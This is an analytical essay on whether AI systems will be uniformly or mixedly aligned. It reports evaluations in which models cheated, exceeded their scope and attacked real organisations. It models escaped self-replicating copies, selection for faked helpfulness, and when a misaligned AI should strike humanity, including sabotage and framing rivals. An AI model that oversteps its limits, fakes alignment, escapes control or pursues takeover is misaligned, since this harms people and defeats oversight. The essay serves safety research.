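The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, meaning that it took a shortcut to the goal that was outside the task's scope or against the rules. This fits Hubinger's view that developers share methods and therefore share faults. But more capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, and AISI concludes that the details of training, including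 alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour. So two equally capable models can differ in alignment because their developers trained them differently. This is only indirect evidence about developers' care, since AISI didn't measure how much effort each company had made.

Even one careful company could produce both aligned and misaligned systems if its methods worked for some kinds of training and not others. A participant in the discussion imagined developers who know how to align models that learn from examples, but not agents that learn by trial and error. Businesses might use the models as chatbots while using the agents to maximise profits.

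*Open-weight* models are another source of a mix of aligned and misaligned systems. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify a copy. Hubinger expected small groups to matter little because their systems would be far behind. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A six-month-old model can still do a lot of harm today, though six months could become a large gap again if AI progress sped up enough.

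Safeguards that a developer builds into an open-weight model may not last. AISI found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data made AI models that work with proteins safer, though further fine-tuning might undo this. These models are very different from chatbots, but the same problem applies to any open-weight model, because whoever has the weights can keep training it.

Not every modified model is misaligned. A criminal who trains a model to stop refusing requests gets a model that obeys, and the danger comes from what the criminal wants. But if a small lender fine-tunes a model on bad financial advice and unknowingly makes it dishonest about unrelated subjects, the model is misaligned, because nobody intended that. The lender may go on using it for months.

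### How much today's leading models differ

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge that the institute gave to seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so the remaining nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

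| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between the first two models if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents exceeded their scope even with correct instructions. AISI had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often these models misbehave in ordinary use.

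Hubinger's argument that each generation passes its alignment on to the next doesn't fit recent models well. AISI later ran OpenAI's models in a simulation and counted complete attacks on software outside the scope of the test. The oldest of the three, GPT-5.5, never completed one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally carried out these attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify what was in scope.

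By contrast, Anthropic's newer models were less willing than an earlier one to take a severely harmful action in a simulation. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and based the simulation on the one involving Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was willing to take the harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

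OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra is more aligned than Sol. In realistic browsing and office settings, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that another OpenAI test, covering 54,218 tasks, produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. But Astra received more flags than Sol for one fault, searching for login credentials.

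Both sets of results may be right, because office work and simulated hacking are very different situations, and a model can easily be better behaved in one and worse in the other. However, OpenAI has an interest in favourable results, and AISI warns that a model may behave differently if it realises that it is in a simulation. Hubinger asked whether all systems will be *equally* aligned, which assumes that a single scale could rank them, but there doesn't seem to be one for Sol and Astra.

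### A mixture within one model

Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs of AISI's challenge, using the same weights each time. Hubinger and Shah debated whether different systems would be equally aligned, but here one system behaved both well and badly. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was also inconsistent, trying to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity tests.

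Both men are right, in a sense. If "alignment" means how likely each copy is to misbehave in a given situation, a million copies of one model are all equally aligned, as Hubinger expected. But their actual behavior is mixed, with some copies misbehaving and others not. A mixed transition could therefore happen even if a single company supplied every AI system in the world.

Anthropic's assessment describes an internal research model that broke into other companies' systems, concluded that the systems were real, and stopped at once. Anthropic then restarted the model from points in the same run, and it continued the attack in most of the new runs. Its decision to stop the first time may therefore have been luck rather than a sign that it corrects its mistakes.

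This makes it impossible to sort the copies into good and bad ones. If a model misbehaves in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's challenge, and each run is independent, it will still pass five tests in a row about 31% of the time. Shutting down a copy that has misbehaved doesn't help either, because every remaining copy is just as likely to misbehave. The developer has to retrain the model, restrict what it can do or withdraw it everywhere.

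### Is that misalignment or just unreliability?

A system that does the right thing four times out of five could be called unreliable rather than misaligned. Anthropic at first took a similar view. In July it described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were part of a simulation. After further tests, it called the behaviour misaligned.

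The direction of a model's mistakes is a good way to tell whether it is merely unreliable. If it is, it should make mistakes of all kinds, including stopping when it had no need to. Mythos 5's mistakes consistently favoured continuing with the task. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of evidence without the rest of the run. Making it clearer to the model that it wasn't in a simulation barely changed what it did, although it became more willing to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

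Claude Opus 4.7 is a milder case. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. That looks more like carelessness about permission, which is still dangerous on that scale.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents. The company stands to benefit from that finding, but it has also published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. AISI similarly says that its use of "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

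A mostly clean record doesn't rule out a treacherous turn, however. Rerunning a model from the same point can help show whether a change in its behavior is random or triggered. Chance plays a part if the behavior varies under identical conditions, but a change that occurs only when the model is given particular evidence is triggered by something in the situation. Anthropic found some of each in its experiments, but no sign of a trigger that would suggest a plan to gain power.

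Aligned and misaligned behavior therefore already exist side by side, but the differences are mostly between situations and runs rather than between systems. If future models acquire the settled goals Hubinger had in mind, their behavior should vary less between runs, and his prediction that they will all be aligned or all be misaligned would become more plausible.

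## What happens to the mix as the numbers grow?

Misbehaving copies can remain a tiny minority or take over a population, depending on how fast they multiply compared with the rest. Suppose a company's authorised copies grow by 10% a period. Each period, 0.1% of them go astray, meaning they keep running somewhere the company can't switch them off. Defenders find most of these strays, and each stray leaves only 0.5 successors on average. These numbers are made up, since nobody has measured the real ones.

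Let x be the number of strays for each authorised copy. One period later there are 1.1 authorised copies and 0.5x + 0.001 strays, so the ratio stops changing when

x = 0.001 ÷ (1.1 − 0.5)

or about 0.17%. The share settles, but the number of strays keeps growing by 10% a period, because the population that replenishes them does. A million authorised copies would have about 1,700 strays beside them, and 24 periods later both numbers would be about ten times larger. The strays wouldn't have become any better at surviving, and a company that tracked only their share would see no change.

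The result is very sensitive to how well strays do.

| Successors left by each stray | Strays per 1,000 authorised copies in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 5 |
| 1.05 | 20 |
| 1.09 | 100 |
| 1.1 or more | Rises without limit |

Strays that leave fewer than one successor each die out without new arrivals. If the company shut down all its authorised copies, 1,700 strays leaving 0.5 successors each would be gone in about 11 periods. Strays leaving 1.05 successors each would keep growing after the shutdown, even if they had made up only 2% of all copies before it. Strays that leave more than 1.1 successors each grow faster than the authorised copies. At 1.2 successors each, they would go from 0.17% of all copies to a majority in about 50 periods.

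The sum covers only AI copies that have escaped their developer's control. These aren't always misaligned, since a stolen copy may obey the thief. Authorised copies can misbehave too, but the sum leaves them out.

### Selection among the strays

The weakest part of the calculation is the fixed 0.5, because strays that hide well leave more successors than others. Suppose there are 1,000 strays and no new arrivals. 990 of them leave 0.5 successors each, while the other ten happen to hide better, leave 1.2 each and pass the advantage on. The total falls to about 44 by the seventh period, and the defenders would probably think they were winning. By the tenth period there are about 63 strays, nearly all descended from the original ten, and the total then grows by about 20% a period.

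Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection will shape AI in general. Natural selection requires only variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants reproduce, so it can act on things that aren't alive. AI models differ from one another, new models resemble the ones they came from, and some spread much more widely than others.

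Selection often favours selfish traits, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) defines as traits that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans. This can happen without anyone intending it. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system helps engineers build a more intelligent model that is harder to interpret. The engineers may be delighted with the new model, but people have lost some control.

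*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, makes a related argument about AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection happens in the open and human control erodes. They draw on decades of experiments with self-copying programs, in which cheating and parasitism appeared even in very simple systems.

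Müller and colleagues don't think breeding is safe either. Imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever helps a system escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Farmers have mostly avoided this problem because the traits they wanted, such as more milk, didn't help animals escape. AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them. The danger could arise even without superhuman intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates its hosts without any intelligence.

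This is a good argument for taking escape seriously. It is weaker as a prediction about the whole population, because selection can also favour cooperation, as it has with dogs, which have thrived by being useful to people.

### When does selection favour helping people?

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines might treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao (2026) test that idea with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Their AI population is divided into lineages, and the members of each lineage, such as the copies of one developer's model family, inherit the same way of behaving. Each time step is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts roughly three months to a year.

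In each cycle, a copy either provides a service to people or spends all its resources on replication. Lo and Zhao call the first action "aligned" and the second "self-directed". Providing the service reduces the copy's number of successors by a fraction *c*.

The word "aligned" has an unusual meaning here. An obedient trading agent would count as self-directed if its owner spent all the agent's profits on more trading agents. The *aligned share* is also a share of actions, so in a lineage with a share of 28%, each copy has a 28% chance of helping in a given cycle. It doesn't mean that 28% of the copies are trustworthy. This fits the evidence from Claude Mythos 5, which behaved well in some runs and badly in others with the same weights.

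Helping people would die out if it only put the helpful AI lineages at a disadvantage. The benefits to people wouldn't prevent this. Even if people grew richer and built more data centres, self-directed lineages could use them too. To survive, a helpful lineage needs some advantage that its rivals don't share.

Lo and Zhao find that shared failures can give AI copies a reason to help people. Copies of an AI model depend on the same weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop them all. That could be many copies, since OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem in September 2026. In Lo and Zhao's model, each cycle has a probability *p* of such a failure, after which copies need to be restored. If people restore helpful copies first, helping works as insurance.

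People can make mistakes about which copies to restore. They restore a helpful copy with probability *s*, the *targeting accuracy*, and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*. If they give no extra rewards in normal times, selection favours this aligned share:

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)h/r

Here r = 2s − 1 is how much more likely a helpful copy is to be restored than a self-directed one, and h is AI's capacity to restore itself divided by the human capacity. A negative result means 0%, and a result above one means 100%.

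The p/c term is the value of the insurance, which rises as shocks become more frequent and falls as the cost of helping rises. The next term subtracts for the self-directed copies that people restore by mistake, and the last subtracts for the restoration that AI can do without people.

Suppose the chance of a shock is 0.02, the cost of helping is 0.05 and targeting accuracy is 0.9. If AI can't restore itself, the formula gives a share of 0.40 − 0.12, or about 28%. The share falls to about 3% if AI has 20% of the human restoration capacity, and to zero if it has more than about 23%. Changing the accuracy gives the following shares.

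| AI's own restoration capacity, relative to people's | 80% accuracy | 90% accuracy | 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 28% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 16% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 3% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

A lineage that helps 28% of the time ends a normal cycle about 1.4% smaller than a purely self-directed rival that began at the same size. After a shock, people restore 32% of its copies and only 10% of the rival's. Shocks come once in 50 cycles on average, but the higher restoration rate more than makes up for the small losses in between. If the lineage helped all the time, people would restore 90% of its copies, but it would lose 5% in every normal cycle and do worse than the self-directed rival over time.

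The mixture is possible only if copies act independently. If all the copies in a lineage do the same thing in each cycle, as Hubinger's argument about uniform systems might suggest, selection favours either 0% or 100%. The 28% in the example above would fall to zero, but raising the targeting accuracy from 90% to 93% would bring it to 100%. A population of closely coordinated copies could therefore respond abruptly to a small change in how well people judge them.

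Rewards in normal times make even more difference. With independent copies and no capacity for self-restoration, a bonus worth about 4% of a copy's normal output, given with the same 90% accuracy, would raise the favoured share from 28% to 100%. A 6.25% bonus would raise it to 100% no matter how well AI could restore itself. Customers already pay for useful AI, so the case without rewards may make the present look worse than it is. But what is useful to customers can be bad for everyone else, and if the AI population became much larger, people might be unable to afford bonuses on that scale.

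### How the incentive can disappear

Lineages may find better insurance than helping people. In the running example, a copy that gives up 5% of its output to help people gains extra protection worth 80% of the human restoration capacity. If spending the same 5% on backups and repair tools protects it better, selection favours the backups. In Lo and Zhao's model, small improvements in the tools don't change the aligned share until they pass this threshold, and then the share drops straight to zero.

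Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can supply only a fixed amount of restoration, the amount per copy shrinks as the AI population grows, while AI's own capacity per copy stays the same. If AI's capacity starts at 2% of human capacity, the favoured aligned share starts at about 25% and reaches zero once the population is a little over 11 times its original size, which takes about 25 cycles at 10% growth per cycle.

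That loss is permanent if the AI population can keep growing without people. Lo and Zhao simulate a lineage whose copies leave 1.5 successors in a normal cycle and face a 5% chance of a shock. If each copy leaves 0.5 successors after a shock without human help, the population keeps growing and helpfulness eventually disappears permanently. If each leaves only 0.0003, shocks keep shrinking the population and helpfulness returns each time. Dependence on people has to be nearly total for shocks to have this effect, since the lineage would keep growing even at 0.001.

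The dilution result applies best to scarce resources, such as technicians' time and spare hardware. A software patch can repair a million copies as easily as a thousand, and Lo and Zhao treat restoration that way elsewhere in their analysis. How quickly growth erodes the incentive therefore depends on what kind of repairs AI needs, which could change as the technology does.

People's willingness to judge AI systems carefully may not last either. Judging them takes effort, but everyone benefits from the good behaviour that results, including people who restore systems at random. Careful targeting is therefore a *public good*, which people have an incentive to leave to others. In the model, if careful people gain no special benefit, they do worse than everyone else and gradually disappear.

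Careful targeting also achieves nothing unless enough people practise it. In the running example, with no self-restoration by AI, average accuracy must exceed about 78% for selection to favour any help. If careful people are right 90% of the time and everyone else chooses at random, more than 69% of the population has to be careful. Above that share, additional careful people make AI more helpful, so careful targeting can sustain itself if those who practise it keep enough of the benefit.

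This part of the model seems the least realistic. Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as a heritable trait that spreads or dies out over human generations, but societies can pay for careful evaluation, just as they pay for food inspectors out of taxes. The free-rider problem is real, especially between countries, but it is a reason to pay evaluators and doesn't show that careful evaluation must disappear. A hospital whose systems had failed would probably still want them back at once, no matter who was supposed to be evaluating them.

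### Controlling which systems spread

People can currently refuse to deploy an AI system, which is a more direct method than rewarding AI after a failure. Lo and Zhao represent this refusal as a penalty in which a copy loses a fraction of its successors if inspectors judge it self-directed. In one example, inspectors misjudge one copy in ten, and helping reduces a copy's successors by 10%. Faking helpfulness reduces them by 15%, and replicating outside human control reduces them by 20%.

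Honest help spreads only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a smaller penalty, self-directed copies still do best. With a larger one, fakes do best, because inspectors sometimes penalise helpful copies by mistake but never penalise a successful fake. People could also make inspections more accurate. If inspectors misjudged one copy in 20 instead of one in ten, even the maximum penalty would favour honest help in this example.

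The same selection pressure underlies Müller and colleagues' warning about escape, but Lo and Zhao show that it doesn't have to prevail. The outcome depends on how much effort deception takes and how accurate the inspectors are. Harsh penalties with poor inspection are the worst combination, and they could produce a population that looked almost entirely aligned until the controls ended.

Genuine helpfulness can also fade after controls end. Suppose fully helpful and fully self-directed lineages start in equal numbers and people restore both kinds equally, but the helpful ones make 5% fewer copies each cycle because they spend resources on helping. After 50 cycles, there would be about eight helpful copies for every 100 self-directed ones.

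The decline is much slower if people continue to favour helpful copies. In three simulations where they did, the average aligned share was at least 87% over the first 50 cycles, although it was falling towards values between 20% and 48%. It typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to those values. At two cycles a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years, which would make the final values almost irrelevant to decisions today. If automated research shortened the cycle to a week, 600 cycles would take less than 12 years.

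### Some help may not be enough

Selection favours whatever share of help is best for the AI lineage, and people may need more. Lo and Zhao assume that human numbers would grow without AI, that helpful AI activity adds to this growth, and that self-directed activity subtracts from it. Both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. Once they are much larger than people's own growth rate, the share of help that people need is approximately

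required share = harm ÷ (benefit + harm)

where the harm and benefit are for equal amounts of self-directed and helpful activity. If the harm is half as large as the benefit, people need a share of one-third. The running example produced 28% at best with 90% accuracy. AI systems could therefore go on helping people regularly while human numbers fell.

The outcome depends on whether AI can recover from shocks by itself. If it can't, a shrinking human population makes fewer repairs, so each shock damages the AI population more and its harmful influence declines. Lo and Zhao prove that in this case the human population in their model can't dwindle to zero. If AI can restore itself and outgrow people without their help, people lose this protection. A smaller human population also gives AI less reason to help, which makes the decline worse. An insufficient aligned share therefore becomes more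 dangerous as AI depends less on people.

Luck can also decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations with identical settings and starting populations. In one, five shocks during the first human generation slowed AI's growth, giving helpfulness time to pass the required level, and the human population kept growing. In the other, there was only one shock, AI grew faster, and the human population declined. Helpfulness passed the required level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 such simulations.

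The prediction of human decline depends heavily on the assumption that self-directed activity reduces human population growth. A copy that only reinvests its earnings might not have that effect. Müller and colleagues argue that because AI systems and people share resources, an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert some that people need. That is plausible for land and electricity if AI keeps expanding, but it doesn't establish how large the harm would be or when it would begin.

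### Breeding or evolution in the wild?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make the most developed objection to these arguments. They accept that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that this is enough to make it selfish. People with foresight choose which systems to copy, and they can choose docile ones, which Boudry and Friederich compare to domestication. A shorter essay, *The Selfish Machine*, explains that selection can be more or less Darwinian, depending for instance on how faithfully traits are copied and whether small changes have small effects on success.

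In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and notes that it works in software as well as in living things. His example in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is Tierra, a computer world of the early 1990s in which small programs copied themselves without human selection. Some soon evolved into parasites that used other programs' copying instructions. He agrees that similar evolution among advanced AI systems would be dangerous, but thinks today's systems are fully domesticated.

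Müller and colleagues answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers can judge increasingly complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so they may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. This is a fair point about ordinary traits, but a breeder who misjudges a dog can usually cope with the result, and no dog has an incentive to behave differently during the inspection. Lo and Zhao's fakes show why outward behaviour is poor evidence when passing a test determines what gets copied.

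They also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether it succeeds. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" rather than on whole systems struggling to survive. I think Drexler's point counts against a struggle between deployed copies but not against deception. If human raters reward convincing falsehoods, training keeps the parameters that produce them, as in Cotra's story about Alex, even if no copy has an interest in its own survival.

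Boudry's case is strong for authorised copies. Companies and their customers decide which models run, and a developer can remove a trait from the next version instead of waiting for helpful lineages to outcompete the others. Mythos 5's successor, for example, was much less willing to take a severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulation. A change that large in one generation matters much more than the slow selection in Lo and Zhao's simulations.

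But design doesn't guarantee improvement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulation more often than its predecessor. Designed inheritance could also speed up harmful evolution, because AI systems can pass on what they have learned without waiting for useful random mutations. And human choice protects people only if they choose well. A company that selects for revenue may get helpful systems or systems that keep customers spending.

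Strays are different because nobody chooses which of them to copy. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. These tests show that strays could leave successors, but not that they could leave more than one each while defenders were looking for them. Each copy also needs expensive hardware. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less lethal. He expects people to use domesticated AI against the feral kind, which assumes that the domesticated systems will do this.

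### Nobody has measured the numbers

None of the important quantities has a reliable estimate. Lo and Zhao say there is no record of the kind of shared failure their model requires, so even the frequency of shocks is a guess. Targeting accuracy and the effects of AI on human population growth are just as uncertain. The thresholds in their paper are therefore conditions to watch for, and Lo and Zhao warn against treating them as forecasts.

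They tried 400,000 random combinations of values, assuming that people gave no rewards in normal times and that AI couldn't restore itself. Only 2.4% produced enough help for people in the long run, though that figure mostly reflects the ranges they chose. Rewards worth 20% of normal output raised it to 36.4%. Without any rewards, it rose to 99.7% when they assumed more frequent shocks, more accurate targeting, a lower cost to AI of helping, and a lower required share.

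 Cheaper help made the most difference on its own, raising the figure to about 20%.

Müller and colleagues' distinction between breeding and an open ecosystem has a similar gap. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction until somebody defines measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model, not just the model, has become able to evolve.

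The most useful measurements for strays would be how often authorised copies escape and how many successors each escaped copy leaves. The second is more urgent, because if it is above one, shutting down the authorised copies would no longer end the problem. Developers could estimate it in sealed test networks with realistic defences, although strays that hide well in the real world would be the hardest to count.

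## Would aligned systems hold misaligned ones in check?

A mixture of aligned and misaligned systems should be much safer than a population that is misaligned throughout if people can use domesticated AI against the feral kind, as Boudry expects. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) sets out the assumption behind this hope, which is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources and aligned AI could use an equivalent one and gain about as much.

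The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. If they had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the second player's strategy, because an extra mark is never a disadvantage.

Suppose aligned systems control 99% of the world's resources and misaligned ones control 1%. If the misaligned systems find a faster way to build data centres, the aligned ones can use it too. Both sides then grow at the same rate and the shares stay at 99 to 1. People would only have to keep up with the misaligned systems, not outwit them or get rid of them.

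Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the idea with Christiano, pointed out that keeping a share of influence is useful only if influence gets people most of what they want. He also objected that people care about the present, so they would fall behind if they spent half their resources on present needs while misaligned systems saved everything. Christiano thinks this would be a one-time loss, since the half people saved would keep pace from then on. A 99% share would shrink only to 98%, but an even split would leave people with a third.

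Wei Dai's more serious objection is that a system that defers to people will also copy their mistakes. A misaligned rival can plan decades ahead, while an aligned system has to do what its owner currently thinks is sensible. Christiano replied that he imagined the owner's instructions being more like "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" than "start a car company". Wei Dai suspected him of assuming narrow instructions when he argued that such an AI would be safe and broad ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were only components used in training, and that the finished system would follow what its user really wanted.

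That answers the objection in principle, but only if people can safely give the AI an instruction as broad as "acquire influence". An aligned system whose owner has to approve every step would still be slower than a misaligned one.

### When attack is cheaper than defence

Strategy-stealing also depends on people being able to deter attacks or defend themselves, because copying an attack doesn't undo it. If a misaligned system releases a lethal virus, for example, people gain nothing by releasing another.

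An attacker may need to breach only one of the many weak points that defenders have to protect. If 1,000 critical systems each have an independent 99.9% chance of surviving an attack, there is only a 37% chance that all of them survive. But the number of weak points matters much less if no single breach is fatal. An attacker who has to get through three independent layers, with a 10% chance at each, will succeed on average once in 1,000 attempts. The balance between attack and defense therefore depends a lot on how people design what they want to protect.

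People's bodies are harder to redesign, and they need clean air and food, which software does not. In wars between people, the attacker usually wants to live on the land afterwards, which rules out the worst weapons, but a misaligned AI might not care whether the land stays habitable. This physical vulnerability becomes more dangerous later in a transition, once AI no longer needs the human economy.

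AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes wrote the essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) According to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he focuses on all-out attacks before people have strengthened their networks and institutions, especially attacks that trigger a full nuclear exchange. Aligned systems couldn't call back a launched missile even if they ran 99% of the world's computers.

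*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers that scenario less likely because it expects developers to succeed in making AI follow instructions, but it reaches a similar conclusion. As more people acquire an obedient AGI, sooner or later one of them will tell it to hide, improve itself and take over, and whoever does this first will probably win. The essay allows that a handful of holders might survive for a while, as the nine nuclear powers have. The risk grows with the number of holders. If each has a 0.1% chance of ordering an attack in a given year, the yearly risk of an attack is 0.9% with nine holders and 63% with 1,000.

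The essay also quotes the writer Eli Tyre, who says this kind of danger requires a decisive weapon that favours either attackers or the more intelligent side, and that somebody can develop cheaply or quietly. Attackers choose their weapons, so one suitable weapon is enough. But a weapon that favours intelligence would help aligned systems if they were more capable, so it matters who has the best AI as well as who has the most.

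*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* accepts that better defensive technology will do some good, but doubts that many technologies promoted as defensive would make catastrophic conflict rarer. A missile shield, for example, protects a country from attack but also makes it safer for that country to attack first.

### Restraints on one side only

Aligned systems may know how to stop a misaligned one but not be legally allowed to. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that the people and companies controlling a defensive AI have to obey the law, so their AI would have to as well. If a rogue system were running on rented servers abroad, a defender might have no right to break in and shut it down. Governments could authorise such action in advance, much as courts issue search warrants. But this would let AI systems attack computers at high speed, and Claude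 Mythos 5 has already attacked real organisations when it shouldn't have.

Owners of aligned systems might also refuse to match a misaligned rival's growth. The rival could cover farmland with factories, and the owners could in theory do the same, but they would give up what they were trying to protect.

Some goals may also be harder for AI to pursue than others. Strategy-stealing depends on a system being about equally good at whatever people ask of it. Training works best when success is easy to measure, so AI might become much better at making money than at giving children a good education. A misaligned system whose only goal was to get more computers would then have an advantage over an equally intelligent one trying to improve people's lives. People could avoid this for a time by telling aligned systems to gather resources first and leave the harder goals for later. But they might never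 get round to those goals, and Christiano himself worries that people will hand their resources to an AI that merely seems like a good idea at the time.

### Strike now or wait?

Misaligned systems may not all be on the same side. If one wants to fill the world with paperclips and another with pencils, each is a threat to the other as well as to people. A simple model treats this as a battle royale, in which every system wants the whole world and only one can have it:

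chance of final success = chance of beating humanity ÷ number of competing systems

The division assumes that once humanity is beaten, all the competitors, including the system itself, are equally likely to win the fight that follows. Suppose a system starts alone, with a 1% chance of beating humanity. In one version, its chance doubles every year while the number of competitors grows by 50%. The other version swaps the two rates.

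| Years the system waits | Chance of final success if it improves faster than rivals multiply | Chance of final success if rivals multiply faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.10% |

When the system improves faster, its best move is to wait until it is certain to beat humanity. This takes a little over six and a half years, and its chance of final success is then about 6.8%. After that, each year of delay cuts its remaining chance by a third. With the rates swapped, the system is weaker and its position only gets worse, so its best move is to strike at once, even though it will fail 99% of the time.

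Even a strong system can do better by acting early. Suppose it has another plan whose chance of working triples every year, up to a maximum of 50%. If its competitors grow by half each year, using that plan after three and a half years would give it about a 12% chance of final success, well above the 6.8% it could get by waiting for certainty.

Aligned systems affect the first part of the sum, since they make humanity harder to beat. If aligned systems improved as quickly as the misaligned system, its chance of beating humanity would stay at 1% while its competitors multiplied, and it would again do best to strike immediately. Good defences could therefore lead to more attacks in the short run, most of which would fail. A patient system might instead try to change the rates by sabotaging other developers, or by staging a limited attack and letting a rival take the blame, so that frightened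 governments slowed AI development.

The model's biggest weakness is how it counts competitors. Copies that share a goal aren't rivals, so if AI systems turn out as uniform as Hubinger expected, a million of them might count as a single competitor. The model also assumes that a system knows its own odds. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists reasons real systems might act early anyway: they could be overconfident, misunderstand their situation, or want something much smaller than the world.

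### Alliances and informers

Misaligned systems could pool their knowledge and attack together, which would be worse for people than an attack by any one of them. But the allies might also have reason to betray one another. Suppose two systems each have a 50% chance of winning in the end if both wait. If only one attacks the other, the attacker's chance is 51% and the other's is 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each system does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had waited.

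If betrayal gave the traitor 49% instead of 51%, the result would change, and two systems that trusted each other would both do better by waiting. Nobody knows the real payoffs, so the model can't show that alliances would collapse.

Systems might also avoid fighting by merging their goals. The paperclip and pencil systems could agree to divide the world 70 to 30, according to their strength. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational rivals should usually find a deal that both prefer to war, and fail mainly when they conceal their strength or can't commit to keeping a promise. AI systems might overcome both problems if they could inspect each other's code and prove what they would do. That would make them less likely to fight one another, but people would benefit only if they were included in the deal.

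People can use the rivalry while it lasts. A misaligned system that informs on another earns people's trust and gets rid of a competitor. If one system came close to victory, the rest would have a strong reason to help stop it. Developers could encourage systems to inform on each other by rewarding accurate reports. But a system might make false accusations to remove a rival, or keep quiet about a plan that threatened people and not itself.

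### Would misaligned systems rather trade?

In the battle-royale model, systems get no reward for keeping the peace, and some critics of takeover scenarios think this leaves out the most likely outcome. They argue that as long as AI grows gradually, no single system will hold most of the power, so a system with strange goals will usually do better by working within the law than by starting a war it may lose. It could become far richer than any person by selling its labour, and would then have little to gain from robbing people. It would also want property rights to survive, because newer systems will eventually overtake it. Similarly, societies don't seize the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would worry that they were next.

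The model gives this view some support. If a failed attack leaves a system with nothing, and it values a share of the world in proportion to its size, then in the first version it should prefer a guaranteed 7% share to any attack. With the rates swapped, it should accept any guaranteed share above 1%. A system that dislikes risk would settle for less. But a developer that plans to replace the system next month can't credibly promise it anything unless some law or institution would enforce the promise afterwards.

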